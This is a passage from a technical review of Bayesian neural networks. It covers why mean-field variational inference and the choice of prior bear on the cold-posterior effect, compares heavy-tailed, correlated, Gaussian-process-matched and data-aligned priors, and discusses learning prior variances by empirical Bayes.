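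Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, had analysed the same kind of model. They trace the problem to the many changes in the weights that leave their sum, and so the prediction, unchanged. The exact posterior is wide along all these directions. An independent Gaussian that made the right predictions would incur an ELBO penalty proportional to the number of weights, which it can avoid only by reverting to the prior.

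Odgers and colleagues simulated data on a single line with 2 weights and with 1,024 weights, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. With 2 weights, MFVI was close to the exact posterior at T = 1, and cooling improved the test NLL only slightly. With 1,024 weights, MFVI's predictions at T = 1 were almost indistinguishable from the prior's and scored far worse than the single MAP estimate, but cooling to the right temperature recovered the exact posterior's score. Cooling too far worsened the score much less than cooling too little, because the exact variance was much closer to zero than to the prior variance.

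The pattern changed on test inputs orthogonal to the training data. With two weights, temperatures above 1 gave the best NLL. With 1,024 weights, the best temperature was about 1, because the training data don't constrain the weights in these directions and the exact posterior also keeps the prior's variance there.

They then fitted a wavy one-dimensional curve with 16 and with 1,024 bell-shaped basis functions. The exact posterior's predictions were very similar in both cases. MFVI matched them with 16 functions but greatly overestimated the uncertainty with 1,024.

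For real data, they used regression tasks from the UCI repository, with 500 basis functions and 15 random splits of each dataset. To create an out-of-distribution test set, they sorted the data by one feature and held out part of the range. They tried 100 temperatures and measured the distance between the MFVI and exact predictions in five ways. On the training inputs and the ordinary test inputs, the match was closest at a temperature below 1 for every dataset and measure. On the out-of-distribution inputs, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1.

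These temperatures best reproduce the exact posterior, but they need not best predict the labels. In the simulations they do both because the model is correct. But the HMC average of Izmailov and colleagues did badly on corrupted images, so a warmer MFVI posterior might match the exact one better on unfamiliar inputs and still predict worse.

### From linear regression to networks

In linear regression, MFVI at least gets the posterior mean right. In a neural network, where the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, it can get the mean wrong too. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma et al., 2022) proves that the predictions of the best MFVI posterior converge to the prior's predictions as the layers get wider. The proof covers networks of any depth with a Gaussian likelihood and an odd activation function, such as tanh.

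They argue that the best approximation must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, so its divergence from the prior cannot exceed the largest possible gain in fit to the data. This limit does not depend on the network's width, but the wider the network, the less a fixed amount of divergence can move its average prediction. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, networks with more than about 1,000 hidden units had mean predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean.

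Coker and colleagues show by counterexample that this result does not hold in general for ReLU, the most common activation function, although ReLU networks can still underfit. Their theoretical bounds are also too loose to apply at the widths people normally train.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out how much tempering a wide network would need. Their network has one hidden layer and no activation function, so it computes a straight line. With 50 observations of a single input scaled to have an average square of 1, noise variance 1 and a best-fitting slope of 1, the exact posterior has a mean slope of 0.98 in the limit of a very wide network. By their formula, MFVI predicts a slope of exactly zero once the network has more than 2,500 hidden units.

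Tempering the likelihood cannot recover both the mean and the variance at the same temperature. As the number of hidden units M grows, the temperature T must shrink in proportion to 1/√M to recover the mean, but in proportion to 1/M to recover the variance. In the same example with 10,000 hidden units, the mean stays at zero for every temperature down to 0.5. Recovering the variance takes a temperature of the order of 0.0001, and by then the mean has overshot the exact posterior mean and equals the ordinary least-squares fit, with no influence from the prior.

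So the simple fix in the two-weight example does not carry over to networks in which both layers are uncertain. Tempering still keeps MFVI from ignoring the data, and Coker and colleagues suggest that this may be why a small weight on the Kullback–Leibler term works so well in practice. Tempering helps in this way even when the prior and likelihood are correct, so a very low best temperature under MFVI is weak evidence that either is wrong.

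There is little direct evidence from ordinary networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on a one-dimensional wave with IVON, an MFVI optimiser designed for deep learning. Each had two layers, with 16 units per layer in one network and 512 in the other. Both networks' mean predictions fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider error bars, as the theory predicts. Odgers and colleagues did not compute the exact posterior for either network, so the experiment does not show whether the larger network's uncertainty was too large. In their conference slides, they call the extension to deep learning a conjecture.

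Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, offer some indirect evidence that approximate inference contributes to the effect. They fitted small MFVI networks to two synthetic regression tasks with known noise, trying 750 combinations of seven settings on each task. Within the tested range of 0.1 to 10, smaller weights on the Kullback–Leibler term gave better accuracy and better error bars on both tasks. The data were neither augmented nor curated, so neither practice can explain the result. However, the combinations included priors centred as far from zero as 2 and −2, and weakening a badly centred prior would help under any method of inference.

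The best prior variance differed between the two tasks. On its own, the prior's standard deviation explained 1% to 5% of the variation in the scores, compared with 12% to 23% for the learning rate. Most of the variation came from interactions between settings, so tuning the prior with everything else fixed could easily give misleading results.

None of this explains the original cold-posterior result, because Wenzel and colleagues used a sampler that can represent correlations between weights. For MFVI, the gap of three percentage points to HMC on CIFAR-10 is a rough estimate of how much the approximation hurts performance on a real network.

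### Seven methods and four priors

If the prior caused the cold-posterior effect, changing the prior should change the effect under any inference method. Cheng and colleagues tested this with practical inference methods. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. For each combination, they lowered the temperature of the whole posterior from 1 to 10⁻⁷ and averaged results over three random seeds.

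The four priors were the Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t distributions. The last three have heavier tails than the Gaussian. The seven methods fall into three groups:

- *Mean-field methods.* Bayes by Backprop uses ordinary stochastic gradients, and IVON uses updates that resemble those of the popular optimiser Adam.
- *The linearised Laplace approximation.* This version keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix.
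- *Particle methods.* These train several networks together and push them apart so that they do not all find the same solution. In Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD), each network follows its own gradient and moves away from crowded regions. In Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), each network follows an average of all the networks' gradients, weighted by how similar the networks are. Both also have a function-space version, which pushes the networks' outputs apart instead of their weights.

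The curves for the four priors largely overlapped for every method and dataset, and no prior had a consistent advantage. The clearest separation was for WGD on FashionMNIST, in the uncertainty scores, and even that was much smaller than the differences between methods. The effect of temperature depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Effect of cooling | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop and IVON | Large improvement | Worst of all, even at their best temperatures |
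| Linearised Laplace | Varies with dataset and score | Slightly better than the mean-field methods on accuracy and Brier score |
| WGD and SVGD | Little change | Often equal to or better than ordinary training |
| Function-space WGD and SVGD | Slight improvement | Often equal to or better than ordinary training |

Cheng and colleagues point out that the mean-field results fit the theory of Odgers and colleagues. The theory may also apply to Cheng and colleagues' Laplace results. In linear regression, a Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature gives each weight a variance of one divided by its diagonal precision, the same as in MFVI, so it would make the same mistake in the two-weight example.

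The paper's account of the Laplace method is not entirely consistent, since the results section groups it with the methods that have a pronounced effect and the conclusion describes its behaviour as mixed. An earlier paper, *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023), also found mixed results for Laplace approximations, tested without augmentation and with the prior variance set by the marginal likelihood. The best temperature was below, above or equal to 1, depending on the dataset and the score. The coldest setting, which is close to the single MAP network, almost always gave the best accuracy. On most datasets, a temperature that improved calibration reduced accuracy.

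The stability of the particle methods is harder to interpret. The exact posterior may have no cold-posterior effect on these tasks, as the earlier results without augmentation suggest for CIFAR-10. Or the methods may behave as if the posterior were cold at every temperature. They train a handful of networks, each towards a peak of the posterior, and the result is close to a deep ensemble, the zero-temperature limit of a cold posterior. T only changes the strength of the repulsion between the networks relative to the pull of the posterior, so if the repulsion is weak to begin with, lowering T changes little.

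Cheng and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of particle method by the fact that networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function. Pushing weights apart therefore may not produce different predictions, but pushing outputs apart does, and the temperature then has a larger effect on their average.

The comparison has several other limitations:

- *Fixed prior scales.* Each prior kept the same settings throughout, so the experiment varied the shape of the prior and not its width. The two-weight example shows how much width can matter under MFVI. All four priors also treat the weights as independent. Cheng and colleagues say that their results do not show that priors are unimportant, and that structured, functional or learned priors might behave differently.
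- *A small tuning budget.* For each combination of method, dataset, prior and temperature, they searched between 8 and 18 settings of the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size. Some methods may be capable of better scores than they achieved here.
- *Selection by accuracy.* They chose the settings with the highest validation accuracy, which may not give the best uncertainty estimates. They blame this for spikes in the Laplace method's NLL and calibration error.
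- *Incomplete coverage.* They ran the Laplace method only with the priors that its software supports.

The paper plots its scores instead of tabulating them, so it shows a clear ranking of methods but not the exact gaps between them. It advises practitioners to choose the inference method first, starting with ensemble-like methods such as WGD at a low temperature, then to tune the temperature on validation data, and only then to compare simple priors.

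That advice may not apply when the averaging is more accurate. In a 2022 study that sampled with stochastic-gradient MCMC, Fortuin and colleagues found that priors with heavier tails than the Gaussian improved predictions and weakened the cold-posterior effect. They also tested MFVI and, like Cheng and colleagues, found that the results depended little on the prior, so a crude approximation such as MFVI may hide the benefit of a better prior.

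## Do richer fixed priors do better than the isotropic Gaussian?

The most informative tests of richer priors use samplers instead of MFVI. In these tests, richer priors often beat the isotropic Gaussian, but the best prior depends on the architecture, the data and the score. This section covers *fixed* priors, which researchers choose before sampling, without fitting their parameters to the labels.

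### What a Gaussian on weights implies about functions

People rarely have beliefs about one weight among a million, but they often have beliefs about functions, such as how quickly the output should change with the input. Every prior on weights implies a prior on functions, which can be strange. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew the weights of fully connected networks from N(0, 1) and plotted the resulting functions. The functions came closer to horizontal lines as the number of layers increased.

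A chain of linear layers with one unit each shows how this can happen. The network computes y = w₁w₂⋯w_L x, and every weight has the prior N(0, 1). The slope has variance 1 at any depth, but its typical size (the geometric mean) is 0.53 with one layer and 0.006 with eight. Most of the eight-layer networks are nearly flat, and a few very steep ones keep the variance at 1. The same prior on each weight therefore gives a very different prior on the function at each depth.

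Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a vague prior on weights can still imply a structured prior on functions, because much of that structure comes from the architecture. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filter at every position, so shifting an image shifts its features whatever the weights are.

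The HMC study described earlier supports this view, since changing the Gaussian's variance or switching to a logistic prior made little difference. The prior-predictive test of Wenzel and colleagues counts against it, because ResNets drawn from the prior put nearly every image in the same few classes despite the architecture's built-in structure.

### Directions in which the prior matters

How much the prior matters also depends on how tightly the data constrain the weights. Networks with more hidden units than the task needs have many flat directions, along which the weights can change without altering the predictions on the training data. Kobialka and colleagues, who described the prior conformity of such weights, work out how the Gaussian prior divides the computation among redundant units.

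A larger ReLU network can replace one hidden unit of a smaller network with several copies that together produce the same output. Under the Gaussian prior, the copies' shares of that output follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2, where p is the number of inputs to the unit. With two copies, each share averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.15 when the unit has 9 inputs and 0.05 when it has 99. The Gaussian therefore favours an even split, and more strongly for units with many inputs.

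Kobialka and colleagues prove a related result about the layers of ReLU networks without biases. If every layer has a Gaussian prior with the same variance, the data raise or lower the expected sum of squared weights by the same amount in every layer.

A different prior would favor different weight settings, as Kobialka and colleagues point out, but in these examples all of those settings give the same function, so the choice of prior does not affect predictions. The prior has more influence on predictions along directions in weight space that leave the network's outputs unchanged only on the training inputs. Networks that differ along these directions can make different predictions for a new input, and the prior determines how much those predictions vary.

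### Priors modelled on trained weights

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for better priors in the weights of ordinary networks, since these are known to predict well. They trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They used SGD without weight decay, so that no Gaussian penalty would shape the result. They found two departures from the isotropic Gaussian:

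- *Heavy tails.* The fully connected and convolutional networks had more very large weights than a Gaussian allows, and a Laplace distribution fitted better. In the ResNet, the early layers had heavy tails and the later ones were close to Gaussian.
- *Spatial correlations.* Within a 3 × 3 convolutional filter, weights for neighbouring pixels had similar values. The ResNet showed this in every layer, most strongly in the later ones.

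Fortuin and colleagues suggest that heavy tails arise because a filter responds to a small region, with a few large weights inside it and many near zero outside. A limitation of the method is that, without weight decay, weights that do not affect the training predictions stay at their random starting values, so the statistics partly reflect the initialisation.

This procedure resembles empirical Bayes, because it uses trained weights to choose a prior that would make them more probable. But Fortuin and colleagues took only the general shape of the distribution from the trained networks. For heavy tails they used a Laplace prior and a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom. With equal variances, the probability that a weight lies more than four standard deviations from zero is 0.006% under the Gaussian, 0.35% under the Laplace and 0.6% under the Student-t.

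For the correlations they used a Gaussian prior in which weights in different filters are independent, and weights for pixels j and j′ in the same filter have covariance

cov(w_j, w_j′) = σ² exp(−d(j, j′)/λ)

where d is the distance between the two pixels and λ = 1. The correlation is 0.37 for adjacent pixels, 0.24 for diagonal neighbours and 0.06 for opposite corners. The formula never gives a negative value, so it cannot reproduce the negative correlations between distant pixels that they found in the first layer of the small convolutional network.

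The sampler was a version of SG-MCMC with the rescaling and diagnostics that Wenzel and colleagues had used. Each chain ran for 60 cycles of 45 passes through the data and saved a network after each of the last five passes in a cycle. Each chain discarded its first 50 networks, leaving 250. The experiments used five chains for every combination of prior, temperature, network and dataset, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. On MNIST, the sampler added random noise only in the last 15 passes of each cycle, so the first 30 were optimisation rather than sampling.

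The best prior depended on the architecture:

| Network and data | Best accuracy and NLL | Cold-posterior effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Laplace and Student-t | Heavy tails removed or reversed it |
| Small convolutional, same data | Correlated Gaussian, by a small margin | Present with both Gaussians, absent with heavy tails |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Correlated Gaussian, mainly at low temperatures | Stronger with the correlated Gaussian |
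| Fully connected, nine small regression datasets | No consistent winner | Absent with every prior |

The fully connected networks are the best evidence against the Gaussian prior. At T = 1, heavy-tailed priors clearly improved accuracy and NLL, and temperatures above 1 made the results worse, so the best temperature was close to the T = 1 of Bayes' rule. The priors also ranked in the same order with two to four layers, with other activation functions, and with prior variances four times larger or smaller.

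In the small convolutional networks, all the priors performed about equally well at T = 1. Cooling improved the networks with Gaussian priors but harmed those with heavy-tailed priors. So a prior can remove the cold-posterior effect by making the cold posteriors worse, without improving the Bayesian prediction.

In the ResNet, the correlated prior instead strengthened the cold posterior effect, because it improved predictions a little near T = 1 and much more at low temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that ResNets overfit at very low temperatures and that the correlated prior limits this. The cold posterior effect nearly vanished when they turned off data augmentation, as in the HMC study's comparison, which suggests that the prior on weights was not its main cause on CIFAR-10.

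The results for uncertainty were mixed. Fortuin and colleagues measured the calibration of the MNIST networks on rotated digits and tested whether the networks could recognise clothing images as unfamiliar (out-of-distribution detection). Heavy-tailed priors made the fully connected MNIST networks less well calibrated and left detection about the same. On FashionMNIST, these priors improved calibration but made detection worse. The correlated prior clearly improved both calibration and detection in the ResNet, but only at low temperatures. These results support richer priors less strongly for uncertainty estimates than for accuracy.

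Sampling was also less reliable for the larger network. The worst R-hat for the loss was below 1.01 for the small networks but 1.125 for the ResNet. Fortuin and colleagues took the correlated prior's lower R-hat as a sign that it suits image data. For the loss, however, its R-hat was lower than the Gaussian's only without augmentation, at 1.109 compared with 1.115. With augmentation, it was the highest of the four priors. On the regression datasets, R-hat was between 1.5 and 2.5, so those chains had not converged and the lack of a clear winner means little.

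Theory offers some support for heavy tails. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, prove that suitably scaled heavy-tailed priors let the posterior approach the true function at nearly the best possible rate, without anyone specifying how smooth the function is or how many inputs matter. For a function of ten inputs with two derivatives, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data. If only two of the inputs matter, it takes about 2.8 times as much with the same prior.

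But most of their theorems raise the likelihood to a power below 1, mainly for technical reasons, and this corresponds to a temperature *above* 1. A guarantee about rates of learning also gives little indication of which prior will predict best on a particular dataset.

### Priors matched to a Gaussian process

Tran and colleagues chose a prior over functions first and then adjusted the prior on weights to imitate it. Their target was a Gaussian process, whose *kernel* specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. They used

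κ(x, x′) = α² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / l²)

where α sets the size of the function's variations and the lengthscale l sets how quickly it varies. With α = 1 and l = 2, values at inputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.78, and values at inputs four units apart have a correlation of 0.02. Instead of fixing α and l, they usually drew them from broad distributions.

To compare the network's functions with those of the Gaussian process, they used the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the samples of one distribution to turn it into the other. The algorithm repeats these steps:

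1. Choose a set of inputs at which to compare functions. For the small regression and classification datasets this was 100 points, 70% from the training inputs and 30% at random from the surrounding space.
2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 networks from the current prior, and evaluate all of them at these points.
3. Train a small auxiliary network for 200 steps to give the two groups scores that are as different as possible. A penalty limits how steeply the scores can change, so the difference between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance.
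4. Adjust the parameters of the weight prior by one step to reduce that distance.

The simplest version adjusts one variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer. The hierarchical version treats each layer's variance as unknown and gives it its own distribution, which the algorithm adjusts. The sampler then updates the variance along with the weights. The procedure uses the training inputs but not the labels, although Tran and colleagues write that it takes no data into account.

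This approach removed the fault Wenzel and colleagues had found. With the matched prior, each random convolutional network spread the MNIST digits fairly evenly over the ten classes.

For the test of predictions on CIFAR-10, they ran SG-MCMC without augmentation on three convolutional networks and compared accuracy and NLL:

| Method | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian, T = 1 | 74.7%, 0.748 | 85.3%, 0.498 | 81.5%, 0.581 |
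| Plain Gaussian, cooled | 74.1%, 0.756 | 87.7%, 0.396 | 82.3%, 0.540 |
| Matched Gaussian | 75.2%, 0.736 | 86.9%, 0.429 | 83.3%, 0.518 |
| Plain hierarchical | 75.2%, 0.721 | 87.3%, 0.409 | 86.0%, 0.435 |
| Matched hierarchical | 76.5%, 0.695 | 88.2%, 0.381 | 87.0%, 0.413 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 71.1%, 0.855 | 87.8%, 0.393 | 82.0%, 0.776 |

The matched hierarchical prior did best on every network and beat the cooled posterior of the plain Gaussian. Much of the gain came from the hierarchy. On VGG-16, letting the sampler adjust each layer's variance raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and matching to the Gaussian process added one more point. On PreResNet-20, cooling the plain Gaussian's posterior helped more than matching the plain Gaussian to the Gaussian process. Tran and colleagues cooled only the plain Gaussian's posterior, so it is unclear whether cooling would have improved the other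 posteriors.

The plain Gaussian may also have been a weak baseline, because its variance was fixed at 1. These networks divide each layer's input by the square root of its size, so a variance of 1 gives a much narrower prior than the N(0, I) of Wenzel and colleagues. In a network with one hidden layer, Tran and colleagues tried all 6,561 combinations of nine values for each of the four prior variances. The search took nearly three months of processor time and found slightly better settings than their method did. For that small network, matching functions was mainly a way to find good variances with less computation, and an independent Gaussian with the right variances did at least as well.

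Better priors helped most in settings where Bayesian methods should have an advantage. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the matched Gaussian did much better than the plain one. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a PreResNet-20 with the matched hierarchical prior beat the deep ensemble at every level of corruption. After training on digits, networks with matched priors also gave less confident predictions for images of letters, whereas the ensemble and the cooled posterior tended to be overconfident.

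They also tested *active learning*, in which a model repeatedly selects the examples it is most uncertain about to be labelled. After ten rounds on a protein dataset, the typical error was 3.99 with the matched hierarchical prior and 4.43 with the plain Gaussian. On a dataset of buildings' energy use, the matched priors gave no improvement.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that no theory shows a Gaussian process to be the right target. It is an odd choice for images because the kernel measures distance pixel by pixel, so a photograph shifted slightly to the left can be far from the original. Most of the model's information about images still has to come from the architecture.

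### Priors aligned with the training inputs

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, designed a prior to fix the failure on corrupted images that the HMC study had found. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single trained network, although HMC was five points more accurate on clean images.

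They trace the problem to directions in weight space that don't affect the network's output on the training inputs but do affect it on other inputs. The simplest case is a *dead pixel* near the border, which is black in every MNIST training image. Its weights always multiply zero, so the likelihood does not depend on them and their posterior is the same as their prior. Suppose there are 100 such pixels and the prior variance is 1/100. If noise in a test image gives each of these pixels a value of 1, they add a random signal with variance 100 × 1/100 = 1 to every hidden unit. In a MAP network, weight decay has pushed these weights to zero, so noise in these pixels has no effect.

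The random signals would cancel in the average in a linear model, but they do not in a network with ReLU units. The problem also affects any combination of inputs that stays constant during training, not just dead pixels. If two pixels always have the same brightness, for example, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. Convolutional networks have the same problem when the small image patches their filters process have such regularities.

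Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this with HMC on MNIST. The sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly in directions where the training images hardly vary. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 least variable directions harmed the HMC average but not the MAP network, while noise along the 50 most variable directions harmed both about equally.

Their account also explains why a worse approximation can be more robust. In the earlier example with two weights, MFVI greatly underestimated the variance in the direction that the data left undetermined, and here that mistake is useful. On MNIST digits with added noise, HMC had an accuracy of 43.2%, MFVI 62.5% and the MAP network 70.6%.

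Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace, Student-t and other priors with heavier or lighter tails on each weight, but none matched the MAP network across all the corruptions. On foggy or brightened digits, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with noise, as the HMC study had suggested, but gave little improvement overall.

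Their alternative, called *EmpCov*, gives the first layer's weights a Gaussian prior whose covariance follows the covariance of the inputs:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI), with Σ = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The inputs xᵢ have mean zero, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior variance is αs² + ε in a direction where the training data have variance s², so it is only ε where they never vary. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 dead pixels would add a signal with variance 0.01 instead of 1. For a convolutional network, Σ is the covariance of the image patches. The other layers keep the ordinary Gaussian prior.

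EmpCov improved robustness considerably in two of the three main settings, a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both, it beat the isotropic Gaussian on most kinds of shifted data, especially noisy images and images from a different dataset. It was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched a deep ensemble's NLL and calibration on CIFAR-10.

With the EmpCov prior, the MAP network still did better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. EmpCov alone gave little improvement for a convolutional network on MNIST, so Izmailov and colleagues designed another prior that restricts the sum of each filter's weights.

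EmpCov can also do worse than the isotropic Gaussian. In one test, ten pixels in the MNIST training images were altered to reveal the correct class, and this clue was removed from the test images. The altered pixels vary a lot in training, so EmpCov allows them large weights. In the fully connected network, accuracy fell from 90.8% with the isotropic Gaussian to 87.0% with EmpCov, and the NLL rose from 0.60 to 1.15. EmpCov protects against changes in directions that were constant during training, but not against misleading patterns in directions that varied.

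The same mechanism may partly explain the poor results on small datasets. When there are few images, many combinations of pixels are constant by chance. With an isotropic Gaussian prior and 50 MNIST images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%. This fits the finding of Noci and colleagues that cooling helps more on smaller subsets, and it suggests that the prior is partly responsible.

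### A test in reinforcement learning

*Priors Matter* also tests priors outside classification, using game-playing agents whose networks estimate the total future reward of each action. Each agent samples one network from the posterior, plays by its estimates for a while and then samples another, so a more uncertain agent explores more. A poor posterior therefore affects which data the agent collects as well as how well it predicts.

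The researchers repeated Fortuin and colleagues' inspection of trained weights, using ordinary agents from 18 environments. The weights again had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted much better. They then replaced the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation. At T = 1, this gave significantly higher scores across 30 random starts, even though they had tuned the other settings for the Gaussian. A more flexible prior, fitted to weights from other games, did better still and almost closed the gap to T = 0 in three games.

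Neither prior made much difference at T = 0, where each network is close to a MAP estimate. Tran and colleagues had a similar result on CIFAR-10, where neither their matched Gaussian nor the plain one gave clearly better single networks. In both studies, the better priors mainly improved networks sampled away from the peak of the posterior.

The usual likelihood was also wrong for these games. It assumes Gaussian errors in the reward estimates, and a statistical test rejected that assumption in every environment. When the researchers replaced the Gaussian with a distribution fitted to the real errors, sampling at T = 1 beat T = 0 in every game except one, in which the agent learned nothing. But all of these agents scored much lower than those with a better prior and the Gaussian likelihood. The researchers suggest that the fitted distribution's sharp peak made training unstable.

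## What changes when the prior's variance is learned from the training data?

Searching by hand for a good variance for a zero-mean Gaussian prior is slow. *Empirical Bayes* instead sets the variance to the value that makes the training data most probable. In most experiments, learned variances roughly match well-tuned ones and take far less computation. They can also go badly wrong, because the probability of the training data can only be estimated for a large network, and errors in the estimate carry over into the prior.

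### The best variance for one weight

In the one-weight example, the four observations have an average of 3, which differs from the true slope by an error with variance 0.25. Under a prior with variance v, this average therefore has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance v + 0.25 before the data come in. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

log p(D | v) = −½ log(v + 0.25) − 9 / (2(v + 0.25))

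The first term penalises wide priors, which spread their probability over many possible averages and leave little for the observed one. The second term penalises narrow priors, under which an average of 3 would be very unlikely. The sum is highest when v + 0.25 = 9, so the best variance is 8.75.

| Prior variance v | Probability of the data, relative to the best v | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
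|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000003 | 0.12 | 0.0096 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 8.75 | 1 | 2.92 | 0.243 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 2.99 | 0.249 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.250 |

The penalty is much larger for a prior that is too narrow than for one that is too wide. A single weight leaves the variance very uncertain, since any value between about 1.1 and 1,300 makes the data at least an eighth as probable as the best value does. A network provides more information because thousands of weights can share one variance. If the data determined 10,000 such weights well, the standard error of the estimate would be only about 1.4% of v.

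Minimising the training loss cannot set the prior variance v, because the weight-decay penalty θ²/(2v) disappears as v grows, so the minimum is always at an infinite v. Engineers therefore hold out some labelled data and train a separate network for each candidate value. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, stress that the marginal likelihood avoids both steps, since one training run on all the data can set the weights and the variance together.

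The method can also fail. If the average in the example had been 0.3 instead of 3, then 0.09 − 0.25 would be negative, and the best allowed variance would be zero. The posterior would then put all its probability on a slope of exactly 0, although the data would be compatible with slopes up to about 1.3.

The other failure occurs when we also choose the prior's mean to maximise the marginal likelihood. The best mean is then 3, the estimate from the data, and the best variance is zero, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty. At x = 10, the forecast variance is 1, all of it from noise, compared with 25.3 when only the prior's variance is learned.

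### Learning the variance inside the ELBO

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, so one can raise it by adjusting the approximate posterior and the prior at the same time. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the prior's part. They give each layer its own variance s, and place a broad inverse-gamma distribution with parameters a and b over s. Training then repeats these steps:

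1. Take the current mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of every weight in the approximate posterior.
2. For each layer, with n weights, set s = (Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ²) + 2b) / (n + 2a + 2).
3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler term of the ELBO with these prior variances.
4. Adjust the means and variances of the weights by one gradient step to raise the ELBO.

Without the inverse-gamma distribution, step 2 reduces to averaging μᵢ² + σᵢ² over the layer. In the one-weight example, we replace v with the squared posterior mean plus the posterior variance. If we start at v = 1 and recompute the posterior after each update, v becomes 5.96, 8.53, 8.74 and then 8.75, which is the exact answer.

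The inverse-gamma distribution keeps a layer's variance, s, from reaching zero. Wu and colleagues used a = 1 and b = 10, which adds 20 to the numerator of the formula for s and 4 to the denominator. If all 650 weights in a layer shrank to zero, s would still be 0.03.

They also warn against learning too many prior parameters. If every weight had its own learned prior mean and variance, the prior could match the approximate posterior exactly. The Kullback–Leibler term would then be zero, and maximising the ELBO would become ordinary maximum-likelihood training. This is the one-weight collapse repeated for every weight. A prior with one variance per layer has far too little freedom to match the posterior this way.

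Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine small regression datasets, with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the largest dataset) and 20 random splits into training and test data. They compared it with a fixed Gaussian prior that had one variance for all the weights. They tried several variances for this prior and reported the best result, which favours the fixed prior in the comparison. They estimated the ELBO in two ways, by sampling weights and by a formula that passes means and variances from layer to layer. The table gives the test NLL, which can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

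| Dataset (examples) | Formula: learned | Formula: best fixed | Sampling: learned | Sampling: best fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing (506) | 2.41 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.48 |
| Concrete (1,030) | 3.06 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Energy (768) | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Robot arm (8,192) | −1.13 | −1.12 | −1.14 | −1.13 |
| Naval (11,934) | −6.29 | −6.32 | −5.94 | −6.00 |
| Power plant (9,568) | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
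| Protein (45,730) | 2.85 | 2.84 | 2.87 | 2.89 |
| Wine (1,588) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Yacht (308) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The learned variances did better in 11 of the 18 comparisons, worse in 4 and the same in 3. Most differences are no larger than the reported errors. The clearest gain is 0.04 on wine with the formula, and the clearest loss is 0.12 on yacht with sampling.

Changing the likelihood mattered far more. These networks predict a separate noise level for each input. When Wu and colleagues assumed the same noise level for every input and still learned the prior variances, the NLL rose from 1.01 to 2.09 on the energy dataset and from 0.47 to 1.41 on the yacht dataset.

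### The Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood

David MacKay used another estimate for small networks in 1992. It fits a Gaussian around the trained weights θ̂, as in the Laplace approximation, and computes the area under it. Let h₁, h₂, … be the curvatures of the training loss, summed over examples, along the principal directions of weight space. Then

log p(D | v) ≈ log p(D | θ̂) − ‖θ̂‖² / (2v) − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + v hᵢ)

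The first term measures the fit to the labels, the second penalises narrow priors, and the third penalises wide ones. A direction with no curvature adds nothing to the third term, however wide the prior is along it.

If we hold θ̂ fixed and set the derivative with respect to v to zero, we get the condition that Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, use to choose v:

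‖θ̂‖² = Σᵢ (v − vᵢ), where vᵢ = 1 / (hᵢ + 1/v)

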